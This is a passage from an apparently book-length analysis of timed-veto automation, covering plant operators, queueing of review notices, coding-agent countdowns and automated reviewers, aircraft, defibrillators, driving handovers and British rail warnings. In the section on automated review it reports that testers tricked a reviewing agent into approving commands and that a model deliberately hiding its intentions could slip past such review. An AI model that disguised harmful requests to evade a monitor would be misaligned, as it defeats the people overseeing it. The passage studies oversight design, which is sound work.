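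That record does not show how much the new training improved crews' judgement, since the Army changed several things at once and training time hardly grew. Training could also make operators veto too often. If half of the leaks in a plant's drills are false, operators may come to expect the same on shift, where only one closing in 50 is wrong, and so veto more closings of both kinds. Drills that mix the computer's mistakes with convincing real leaks, and count both correct closings vetoed and wrong ones allowed, would show whether trainees are learning to tell false leaks from real ones.

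Scepticism alone is not enough either. CSET contrasts the Army's trust in Patriot with the Navy, which gave sailors using Aegis a larger role in identifying targets and warned them that the IFF equipment might fail. The Vincennes crew came from that more sceptical tradition, yet they disregarded correct output from their computer.

### Learning from past vetoes

Operators can improve with experience only if they find out when they were wrong. After the battery fired at the F/A-18, its screens showed that it had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crew celebrated. This information came from the same system that had supplied the false target. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct the event accurately. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

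Feedback on a veto is also harder to get, because the veto prevents the action that would have shown whether the veto was right. The solvent plant could deal with this by testing the meters and inspecting the pipe after every notice, including those the operator let pass. It could then calculate both h and f.

Managers can also misuse those figures. In every 1,000 closings, the attentive operator makes 49 false vetoes and only 16 correct ones. If a manager complained about each false veto, the operator would soon veto less often. A fall in f from 5% to 2% might look like an improvement, but if h fell from 80% to 20% at the same time, the plant would go from gaining $86 per closing to losing $20.

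## Many countdowns at once

An operator who is good at spotting false leaks can still miss one while busy with another notice. The response time estimates so far assume the operator turns to each notice as soon as it appears. When several are pending, all but one must wait, and their countdowns keep running.

Suppose the solvent company closes its separate control rooms and puts one operator in charge of many plants, each issuing two notices an hour. A review now takes three minutes on average because every plant has its own piping and history of bad meters, so the company sets a generous veto window of ten minutes.

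### How notices pile up

With 15 plants, 30 notices arrive every hour and take 90 minutes to review. The operator can finish at most 20 of them, so at least a third of the actions go ahead unreviewed. A longer window would only delay this, because the operator would still finish only 20 reviews an hour.

Notices also run out when the operator has time to spare on average, because they arrive in bunches. In the simplest model of a queue, notices arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the operator reviews them one at a time, oldest first. Review times vary at random too (following an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones), and an operator who never paused would finish μ reviews an hour. The chance that a review ends after the window W has closed is then

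exp(−(μ − λ)W).

Here μ is 20 an hour and W is a sixth of an hour. With six plants, λ is 12. A notice's chance of running out before its review is finished is then exp(−8/6), or about 26%, even though the operator is busy only 60% of the time. With two plants, λ is 4 and the chance is about 7%. Even with no wait, the chance would be 4%, because a few reviews take longer than ten minutes.

These figures are upper bounds, because the model keeps every notice in the queue until the operator has dealt with it. A real operator can drop a notice once it has expired, which shortens the wait for the ones behind it. If the operator drops each notice at the moment it expires, even halfway through a review, the share that runs out is

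(1 − ρ)E / (1 − ρE),

where ρ is λ/μ and E is the expression above. This version also works when the notices exceed the operator's capacity.

| Plants | Notices per hour | Work per hour | Late if no notice is ever dropped | Run out if expired notices are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 minutes | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 minutes | 14% | 9% |
| 6 | 12 | 36 minutes | 26% | 13% |
| 8 | 16 | 48 minutes | 51% | 17% |
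| 15 | 30 | 90 minutes | 100% in the end | 38% |

An operator who would stop 80% of wrong closings, given time to review them all, would stop about 70% with six plants and 50% with 15. The true figures could easily be lower. The calculation assumes that countdowns run out no more often on wrong actions than on right ones, but wrong closings often involve the readings that take longest to sort out.

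Assuming that notices arrive at random is also optimistic. A failed power supply could disturb ten meters at once and produce ten notices within a few seconds. At three minutes each, the operator would finish three within the ten-minute window and the other seven valves would close, though the average for the day might still look manageable.

### One operator, several vehicles

Military researchers ran into this problem when they tried to have one person supervise several unmanned aircraft. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) gave people a target-finding task with one, two or four simulated vehicles. Participants worked in one of three ways: by hand, with management by consent, or with management by exception. Their decision aid was right either every time or 95% of the time.

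Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. The effects on workload, awareness and trust were less consistent, and depended on the number of vehicles and the reliability of the aid. The study gives some support to the approval level when one person has several machines to watch. It can't show whether having a veto was better than having none, because no group had automation that acted without giving anyone a chance to object.

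The participants always had a three-dimensional view of the scene, but they used it only when they were not busy. This is discouraging for a veto, because a supervisor with several countdowns running may similarly ignore the camera under the pipe, even though it gives the best evidence that a leak is false.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had each operator use four simulated, highly autonomous aircraft to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. They compared four levels of decision support. The highest, management by exception, carried out scheduled actions unless the operator vetoed them. When the workload was low, operators planned in much the same way at most levels of support. Those who had management by exception showed signs of automation bias, relying too much on the computer even though they could veto its actions.

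Operators in that experiment could also ask for a target's deadline to be moved. When shown explicit recommendations, some became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. This suggests that supervisors can lengthen their own queue, because each time an operator reopens a plan to improve it, the computer has to propose a new one, which somebody must also review.

The computer can lengthen the queue if it replans too often. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) tested three replanning rates with one operator and a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse. So λ is partly a design choice. A plant computer that re-evaluated every valve each time a reading changed might propose slightly better actions, but the operator would have less time to check each one.

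More reliable automation makes fewer mistakes, but a busy supervisor can find each one harder to notice. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a battlefield simulation in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. An aid recommended a choice and was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further with the 80% aid. An aid that only listed the possible pairings, with facts such as distances, did not cause this drop. Nobody in the simulation had a veto, but a veto notice is also a recommendation, which the supervisor accepts by doing nothing.

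### Countdowns in AI agents

Software developers now face the same problem. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes and runs code with little supervision, and one developer may have several working at once. Some of these agents have countdowns that resemble the veto level.

Jules, Google's coding agent, comes closest. It presents a plan before writing code, and the user can request changes or approve the plan immediately. If the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan automatically on a timer, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. The guide describes this as a convenience but doesn't give the timer's length, so a user with several pending plans can't tell which will start first.

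Most of the other countdowns apply to questions the agent has asked. Roo Code, an assistant that works inside a code editor, can select the first of its own suggested answers if the user does not respond. Roo Code's *Auto-Approving Actions* gives a default wait of 60 seconds, which the user can change to anything from 1 to 300. Choosing another answer, editing one or typing a reply cancels the selection. In a December release, Roo Code (2025) fixed a fault that let the timer fire after the user had begun to type, and made the countdown easier to notice.

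*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes encountering such a timer without knowing it existed. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked the developer to choose between approaches. While the developer was thinking, the agent picked one and started work. This happened three times before the developer traced it to a 60-second limit. Anthropic changed the default so that these questions wait for an answer, and its *Settings reference* lists optional limits of 60 seconds, five minutes and ten minutes.

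Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had a similar 60-second limit, according to Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (2026). In a later test version, the agent keeps working while its queued questions collapse into a single line that shows how many are waiting (Daniel Vaughan, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, 2026). New questions carry a countdown, and the user can move between them without losing a half-written answer.

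If five agents each ask a question within a few seconds, and each answer takes half a minute, a 60-second limit leaves time to answer only two. Users of the code editor Cursor have complained about time limits like this. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, the company explains that a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds, even while the user is working in another window. A desktop notification can alert the user but does not extend the time. Cursor treats silence as a refusal, so this is not a restricted-time veto, but one user objected that the limit made it hard to run work in parallel. In another thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user wanted to turn off the time limit on questions.

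These developers have mostly put countdowns on plans and questions rather than on dangerous commands. Roo Code rates automatic answers to questions as low risk and automatic commands as high risk. Dividing actions by type seems sensible, but a default answer to "Which of these two databases should I rebuild?" could do more damage than many routine commands.

### How often people stop an agent

Even data on millions of sessions may not show whether people veto an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

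Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and a good supervisor with a veto would behave as the experienced users do.

An interruption is not quite a veto, though, because the agent has given no notice and set no deadline. Many interruptions also have little to do with wrong actions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Claude, the model behind the agent, sorted the reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not check the underlying conversations by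 hand because of the company's privacy rules.

The larger gap is that nobody counted the wrong actions users failed to interrupt, so the share of wrong actions vetoed in time cannot be calculated. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could mean that experienced users are more alert, that more goes wrong once they stop approving each step, or that they attempt harder tasks.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

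This was the approval level, which has no countdown, and most testers still let the command through. A timed veto would probably not have done better, since someone who clicks "yes" without reading is unlikely to read a notice that needs no click. But people who do not have to click through 50 harmless prompts might have more attention left for the dangerous one. An experiment with the same planted commands and a countdown could settle this.

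The testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to justify, the automated check that was replacing these prompts. But ordinary use gives some reason to take the result seriously, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

If the testers had also refused 3% of the harmless commands, their d′, which measures how well people tell wrong actions from right ones, would be about 0.8, compared with 1.2 for the reluctant plant operator. After 50 prompts, the testers' d′ would be about 0.2, barely better than refusing at random. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different groups of people, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

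Queueing reduces the share of notices that the operator reviews in time, and fatigue from repeated reviews reduces the share of mistakes caught in those reviews. The two effects multiply. If the operator of 15 plants reviews 62% of notices in time and catches 5% of the mistakes among them, the operator vetoes about 3% of all mistakes in time, which makes the veto level nearly the same as full automation with a ten-minute delay.

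### Ways to shorten the queue

The simplest remedy is to rank notices by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose ten of the 30 notices an hour concern serious actions, and the operator always drops other work to review them. By the same formula, about 10% of the serious notices would run out, compared with 38% when the operator takes everything in order. But roughly half of the other 20 would run out.

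Ranking depends on the computer's estimate of the stakes, which may be wrong when its choice of action is wrong. If a program has no record that a reactor holds the last batch of a scarce drug, it will rate closing the reactor's valve as minor. Experiments with one person and several robots also suggest that a computed ranking should guide the operator's attention but not dictate it, because small changes in conditions can make the underlying model badly wrong.

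Deadlines further complicate the order of review. An overloaded operator who always takes the oldest notice will tend to start each review with little of the window left, and the effort is wasted if the window closes before the review is finished. Taking the newest first avoids this but leaves the oldest notices unreviewed. A screen could at least mark notices with too little time left to review, so the operator doesn't start on them.

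Grouping notices helps most when they arrive in bursts. If one failed power supply causes ten notices, a single notice that identifies the power supply might take five minutes to review, whereas ten separate ones would take 30. But a single veto then stops all ten actions. At the solvent plant's prices, blocking ten closings to prevent one mistake is still worthwhile, because it saves a $10,000 batch and lets $4,500 of solvent escape from the nine real leaks. With 25 closings in the group, the escaped solvent would cost $12,000 and the veto would lose money. Letting the operator veto individual items avoids this problem but makes the review longer.

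Some evidence suggests that people examine a group of actions more closely than single ones. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan just to request changes, so the higher rate does not mean that 39% of plans were wrong or that users found the ones that were, but it does suggest that users read the plans. However, the agent may depart from an approved plan later, when nobody is looking.

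Another approach is to have a second program deal with most of the notices. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little harm. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a separate agent reviews them instead and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other three. At ten seconds per prompt, this cuts the time the user spends responding from two hours to half a minute.

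The reviewing agent caught about 90% of invented cases in which Codex went beyond what the user wanted, but testers found ways to trick it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. In the solvent plant, the equivalent would be a second computer that checks the first one's valve closings and passes on only those it doubts.

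Automated review can perform much better than tired people. Anthropic's own automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a smaller gain on a different measure. The rate of failed tasks fell by 9.5% when Google added a second agent to review the Jules plans that no person has to approve.

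A person who reviews what such a filter lets through sees only the cases it missed, and these seem to be hard for people too. Anthropic's check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, about 5%. Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would therefore have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the testers, because they had also been shown all the harmless prompts that a filter would have removed. With three prompts to read instead of 720, they might have read them properly.

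Stopping the clock while the supervisor is busy addresses the queue directly. In the test version of Codex that Daniel Vaughan describes, opening a question clears its countdown, and in Roo Code, starting a reply stops it. These rules protect someone who has already reached the notice, but they don't help with the notices still waiting behind it. A computer also cannot easily tell from the keyboard alone that someone is busy. The developer whose agent kept answering its own questions was thinking without typing.

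A plant could go further and pause every countdown while the operator is reviewing anything. With six plants, the average notice would wait only seven or eight minutes in the queue. With 15 plants, the backlog would grow by ten notices an hour and reach 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Each valve action would in effect need the operator's permission, so the veto level would have become the approval level without anyone deciding on the change. Pausing is also impossible when the process sets the deadline, because a leak that is 60 seconds from a hot surface will reach it whether or not the operator has finished reading.

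For the most severe actions, a designer can choose the approval level, so that none of them goes ahead merely because the operator was busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also advise that a person make the final decision when lives or safety are at stake. They favour automation that changes its level with the operator's workload, and their simulations with several unmanned vehicles supported this. Claude Code uses a simple version of such a rule, in which the agent goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

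The approval level also has a queue, but the queue can be short if designers reserve that level for rare cases. If two of the 30 notices an hour are severe and the operator takes them first, the operator will finish reviewing each one a little over three minutes after it arrives, on average. Because severe notices are rare, the operator is also less likely to approve them out of habit. Both advantages disappear if the company keeps adding actions to the severe list, perhaps after each accident.

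## What the system does when nobody answers

An overworked operator lets some countdowns run out without reading the notice. The computer at the solvent plant then closes the valve, just as it would if the operator had compared the meters and agreed, because in both cases it detects only that nobody pressed the button.

### Four meanings of silence

Someone who doesn't answer a notice may agree with it, still be deciding, be out of the room, or not have seen it. In all four cases, a system at the veto level acts when the time limit expires, while a system at the approval level does not act.

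The better default depends on how much a wrong action costs compared with a wrong wait, and on how often the computer is wrong. With the plant's better meters, closing the valve when nobody answers costs $200 on average (a 2% chance of spoiling a $10,000 batch), and leaving it open costs $490 (a 98% chance of losing $500 of solvent). Closing it is therefore the better default unless more than about 5% of the unanswered closings would be wrong. An operator should start to veto at the same threshold.

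Different costs can change whether the computer should close the valve or wait. If the reactor held a batch worth $200,000, closing the valve would cost $4,000 on average, and the computer should wait. If the plant were empty at night and a leak could run until morning, waiting would cost far more than $490.

The reason for the silence also matters. An operator who has gone to lunch misses right and wrong closings at the same rate, so an unanswered closing still has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the operator is undecided, that chance is higher, because the computer is more often wrong in puzzling cases. Suppose the operator is still undecided when the window closes in half of the wrong closings and a tenth of the right ones. Out of 1,000 closings, this would happen in 10 wrong ones and 98 right ones, so about 9% of these closings would be wrong. Closing the valve would then cost $926 on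 average and leaving it open $454. It is therefore better to close the valve when the operator is absent and leave it open when the operator is undecided, but a level 6 computer closes it in both cases.

A "still checking" button would let an undecided operator respond instead of staying silent, provided the process can wait. Sensors could detect an empty chair, but they are less good at detecting inattention. Inagaki points out that a camera in a car can follow the driver's gaze but may not detect that a driver who is looking at the road is thinking of something else.

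The level also affects what an operator's silence is likely to mean, since doing nothing lets an action go ahead at level 6 but blocks it at level 5. If operators left 95% of notices unanswered at level 6, a manager can't conclude that they agreed with 95% of the actions, or even that they read the notices.

### When silence is a symptom

In some emergencies, the person's failure to answer is a reason for the system to act. For example, the Airbus A350 can descend automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, with a ten-second countdown. At cruising altitude, pilots without oxygen may be able to think and act usefully for less than a minute.

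Conscious pilots who disagree with the descent can stop it with a single action. Pilots who do nothing for ten seconds after such a warning may well be unconscious, or busy with their masks. If the system needed approval to descend, it would depend on the people least able to respond. The consequences also favour descending without approval, because an unnecessary descent wastes fuel and disrupts traffic, while a missing one can kill everyone aboard. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off and its pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot, which was not programmed to treat the crew's silence as a sign of trouble, held the aircraft at altitude and then in a holding pattern near Athens until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died.

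The same reasoning applies to the wearable defibrillator, which protects a single patient. Doctors prescribe this vest to people at risk of sudden cardiac arrest, often for a few months while they decide whether to implant a permanent device. When the vest detects a dangerous heart rhythm, it vibrates, sounds an alarm and warns bystanders of a shock. A conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing two buttons. Otherwise the vest delivers it, typically 25 to 60 seconds after detecting the rhythm, although doctors can set longer delays for some rhythms.

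Pressing the vest's buttons is a medical test as well as a veto. A person in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds, so being able to press them is good evidence that a shock is unnecessary, at least for the moment. The wearer also has to keep holding the buttons, so if they faint, their grip loosens and the vest goes ahead with the shock. If a single press were enough, the veto would stay in force after the wearer had collapsed.

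Inappropriate shocks are uncommon. In the VEST trial, published in 2018, doctors assigned about 1,500 people to wear the vest after a heart attack. Nine of them (0.6%) received an inappropriate shock, and 20 (1.3%) received an appropriate one. In WEARIT-II, a registry of 2,000 wearers, ten people (0.5%) received an inappropriate shock.

Those figures are shares of wearers, so they don't give the rate at which people veto false alarms. Calculating that would require a count of the false alarms that wearers vetoed. But an inappropriate shock to a conscious person is by definition a missed veto, and in the VEST figures, nearly one wearer was wrongly shocked for every two shocked correctly. Some of the nine wrongly shocked wearers may have been asleep, or too startled to find the buttons, so silence doesn't prove that a wearer needs a shock, even where it is strong evidence.

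### A car that asks its driver to take over

Silence can also mean that the person can't take control, and a badly chosen default then gives them control anyway. In 2018, Inagaki and Sheridan examined such a case in "conditional driving automation", a category in the car industry's standard definitions. The car does all the driving, and the person in the driver's seat may do other things but has to take over when the car issues a request. In the 2016 edition of the standard, the car stops driving "an appropriate time" after the request.

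If that time is ten seconds, a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 333 metres while someone puts down their work, looks up and makes sense of the road. Inagaki and Sheridan asked what happens if that person doesn't respond, and used Sheridan's general scale to design different versions of the request. (The level numbers below belong to that scale. The car industry numbers its own categories separately.)

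The baseline request is "take over within ten seconds", and the automation switches off after ten seconds whether or not anyone has taken the wheel. At level 6 the request is the same, but the driver can veto the handover. If the driver vetoes it, the car keeps control and moves to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. If the driver doesn't respond, the automation switches off as before. At level 5 the automation switches off only once the car has confirmed that the driver is driving. Otherwise, the car makes a safe stop.

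The veto here is slightly confusing because it lets the driver stop the car from withdrawing. A driver who vetoes is telling the car to carry on.

To compare the requests, let a be the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, b the benefit when the car brings itself to a safe stop, and c the cost when nobody controls the car. Let R be the probability that the driver takes over, V the probability that the driver would veto the handover if allowed to, and N the probability that the driver gives no answer at all. The three probabilities add up to 1. The expected utilities are

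U(baseline) = aR − c(V + N)

U(level 6) = aR + bV − cN

U(level 5) = aR + b(V + N).

V appears with N in the baseline formula because a driver who wants to refuse cannot signal this to the car. The driver can only hesitate, and the car switches off regardless. The formulas also assume that R is the same for all three requests, since each gives the driver the same information and the same ten seconds.

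Suppose the driver takes over 80% of the time, would veto 10% of the time and is silent 10% of the time, with a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 10. The table shows the value of each outcome and the resulting average.

| Request | Driver takes over (0.8) | Driver wants to refuse (0.1) | Driver is silent (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | −10 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Level 6 | 1 | 0.8 | −10 | −0.12 |
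| Level 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Inagaki and Sheridan define the value of veto power as the difference between level 6 and the baseline, which is V(b + c), or 1.08 in this example. The veto has this value because a driver who feels unready can say so, which prevents the car from being left without a driver in one case out of ten.

Level 5 does even better because the car is no longer left uncontrolled when the driver doesn't respond. Its advantage over level 6 is N(b + c), which also happens to be 1.08 here. If more drivers were asleep or absorbed in a film and fewer were alert enough to refuse, N would grow, V would shrink, and changing the default would be worth more than adding the veto.

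A level 6.5 request, in which the car announces that it is switching off immediately, ranks last, after level 5, level 6 and the baseline, in that order. Fewer drivers manage to take over in so little time, and those who do may drive badly. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that conditional driving automation, as the 2016 standard defined it, was not a sensible target for development. They proposed either changing the definition so that the car continues when the driver does not respond, or restoring a category from the 2014 edition that already worked this way.

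The ranking depends little on the invented numbers. With the same drivers, level 5 beats level 6 whenever b is greater than −c, which means that the car's own attempt to stop is better than having nobody in control. The attempt might go badly, since the car may have asked for help because a sensor had failed, but it would rarely be worse than having nobody in control.

The assumption that drivers respond equally often is weaker. People who know that the car can manage without them may pay less attention to its requests. If R fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at level 5, the utility would still be 0.9, because b is nearly as large as a. But if the car were bad at stopping by itself, with b = −5, the utility would be −2 at level 5 with the less responsive drivers and −0.7 at level 6 with the original ones. A safe default is useful only if the computer can carry it out, and a car that could always do so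 would hardly need to ask the driver.

The level number matters less than what happens when the countdown ends. In another level 6 example from Inagaki (2017), in *Automated Driving*, the car notifies the driver that it will begin a safe stop within ten seconds unless the driver vetoes it. If the driver is asleep, the car stops. The first message also allows ten seconds for a veto, but the automation switches off if the driver doesn't respond. Inagaki asked whether even the safe-stop version was safe enough if the car exerted no effective control during the ten seconds.

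One remedy is to slow the car as soon as it issues the request. This gives the driver more time and a physical signal that something has changed, and it makes any crash less severe. If slowing raised the share of drivers who take over to 85% and the share who veto to 12%, only 3% would stay silent, and the utility of level 6 would rise from −0.12 to about 0.65. The utility of level 5 would rise only from 0.96 to 0.97, because silence was already harmless there.

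For level 5, Inagaki and Sheridan found that slowing the car can even do harm. If the automation is better than the driver in an emergency (b greater than a), anything that encourages more drivers to take over worsens the average result. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows that a prompt takeover is not always good. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot who took control handled the aircraft so badly that it stalled and fell into the Atlantic.

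### Pilots who prefer to be asked

For *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation waits for permission, and the most common reason they gave was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when the workload was high and when the task was not critical.

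Those exceptions fit fairly well with the harm done by waiting or by acting wrongly. Waiting does more harm under time pressure, and a wrong action does less harm when the task is less critical. A heavy workload makes it more likely that a request for consent will go unanswered, in which case the default determines the outcome. But the survey recorded what pilots said they would like, and people can prefer an arrangement under which they perform poorly.

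Olson and Sarter (2001) tested that in a simulator in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while answering air traffic control clearances, the instructions that tell a crew where and how to fly. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two main kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

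Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They missed implementation conflicts most often, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

A change of runway shows how this can happen. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach when a pilot selects another runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction. But if air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the crew to obey the old restrictions. The display shows the new runway the pilot asked for, so the pilot has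 no reason to check whether anything else has changed.

Olson found from earlier research that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the indications they expect to change instead of scanning all their instruments. This works when the automation fails to make an expected change, but works badly when it does something extra, because the pilot is looking elsewhere. Similarly, an operator at the solvent plant who approves closing a valve and then confirms that it has shut could miss that the computer has also restarted a pump.

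Making it easier to consent can also make errors harder to notice. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots using an automated system that loaded clearances directly into the flight computer knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot, although it was correctly following its input.

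Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, associates poor detection with high trust in air traffic control. Pilots who trust the controller have less reason to question a clearance. Low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had used it less and so found its behaviour harder to predict, but this is only a guess.

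The approval level's default protects the plant when the operator is away, asleep or occupied, but not when the operator looks at a bad proposal and approves it. A pilot who misses a conflict in a proposal will approve it under management by consent and fail to veto it under management by exception, so the system carries it out either way. Olson and Sarter's experiment had no group with a timed veto, so it cannot show whether the two mistakes are equally common.

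### Drivers who always answer

The British railway's Automatic Warning System (AWS) has a safe default, because it brakes the train if the driver doesn't acknowledge a warning. Drivers nearly always acknowledge it, but they do so out of habit, so AWS fails in the opposite way to a countdown that nobody answers.

Equipment between the rails triggers the system about 200 yards before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab and the driver doesn't have to do anything. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a cancel button within a few seconds. Accounts of the limit range from about two seconds to six, the figure in Stanton and Walker's *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*. Cancelling silences the horn and turns a disc in the cab yellow and black as a reminder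 of the warning.

The train brakes unless the driver cancels the warning, which puts the system at the veto level. Braking by default suits a driver who has collapsed or fallen asleep. But drivers use the same button press to acknowledge the warning and to stop the train from braking. The correct procedure at every signal that triggers the horn, even a red one, is to cancel the warning and then control the train by hand. Good drivers therefore veto the automatic brake every time, and a veto doesn't show whether the driver has looked at the signal.

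Most warnings do not call for an immediate stop. In four-colour signalling, a double yellow means that the next two sections of track are clear, and a single yellow means that only the next one is. The same horn also sounds for other things, including some speed restrictions and level crossings. In a sample of 21 warnings that Stanton and Walker cite, drivers braked after three and accelerated after five, which was appropriate in the circumstances.

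Cancelling therefore becomes a very fast reflex. In another small sample of train recordings, drivers took 0.6 seconds on average to cancel, with a range of 0.49 to 0.89 seconds. Some cancelled the horn before it sounded, apparently by pressing the button repeatedly as they approached the equipment, which is visible from the cab. Observers also saw drivers resting a hand over the button in advance. An automatic stop is highly inconvenient, so drivers have a strong reason to cancel quickly. A longer window would not help them, because they use only a fraction of the current one.

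On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with a high-speed train at a combined speed of 130 miles an hour. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400. The driver of the commuter train had cancelled three warnings in a row.

The first warning was for a double yellow signal, and the driver took 1.15 seconds to cancel it. The second, for a single yellow, took 0.65 seconds. The driver cancelled the third, for the red signal, just as quickly and then increased power. The reminder disc did not help tell the warnings apart, because it turned yellow and black at the first one and stayed that way.

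Stanton and Walker added up typical times for hearing a horn, looking at a signal, reaching for a button and pressing it. The driver's first response fitted a sequence of identifying the signal and then reaching for the button, which would take about 1.2 seconds. The later two fitted a sequence without looking or reaching, which would take 0.64 seconds. Stanton and Walker interpret this as a change from reacting to each warning to acting ahead of it. The match is striking, but it relies on general-purpose timings, and there is no recording of where the driver was looking.

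Lord Cullen's public inquiry put more weight on the signal itself. It concluded that a poor view of the signal and low, bright sunlight had led the driver to believe that the line was clear, though Cullen could not fully explain the driver's actions. Experience may also have played a part. The driver had qualified just over a month earlier and had driven out of Paddington only 20 times. On 19 of those trips, the signal on that gantry was green, and on the other it changed from red to green as the train approached, so every cancellation there had been harmless.

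A later incident shows the same pattern more plainly. In August 2007, a train passed a red signal near Didcot. Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) concluded that the most likely explanation included the driver expecting the previous signal, a yellow, to clear, losing concentration, and cancelling two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. The warning worked and the driver had enough time to respond, but cancelling the warnings did not show that the driver had checked the signal.

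If drivers cancel every warning, the automatic brake never operates, and the system in effect becomes closer to manual control. When people ignore a countdown instead, the system becomes closer to full automation. Even after the brake has stopped catching mistakes, it still protects against incapacity, because an unconscious driver cannot press the button to cancel the warning.

A cancellation can also stay in effect after the situation that prompted it has changed. The trade magazine Rail Engineer describes a train that receives a warning, stops at a station, and then sets off again while the signal ahead is still red. The driver has already cancelled the only warning for that signal. Cabs therefore have a reminder switch that the driver sets at the station and that cuts off power until the driver releases it. Some companies came to teach drivers to use it on the move as well. The driver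 at Ladbroke Grove had been taught to do this but did not set the switch at the last yellow signal. Stanton and Walker suggest that still having power may have persuaded him that the signal had not been yellow.

Railways eventually stopped relying on the cancellable brake alone. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history from Britain's rail regulator, says the industry had rejected full automatic train protection across the network because of its cost. The joint inquiry after the crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove recommended a short-term solution for no more than ten years. The Train Protection and Warning System, which the railway finished fitting in 2003, brakes a train that passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has cancelled the earlier horn.

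The new system keeps acknowledgement separate from the decision to brake, and a plant could easily do the same. One button would silence the alarm and leave the countdown running, and another would keep the valve open. Pressing the first by reflex would not stop the valve from closing. The plant could also ask operators to give a reason when they press the second, such as "faulty meter" or "no leak on camera", though operators who used it every few minutes would probably learn to pick the first reason on the list.

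## Whether a veto can be used and whether it stops the action

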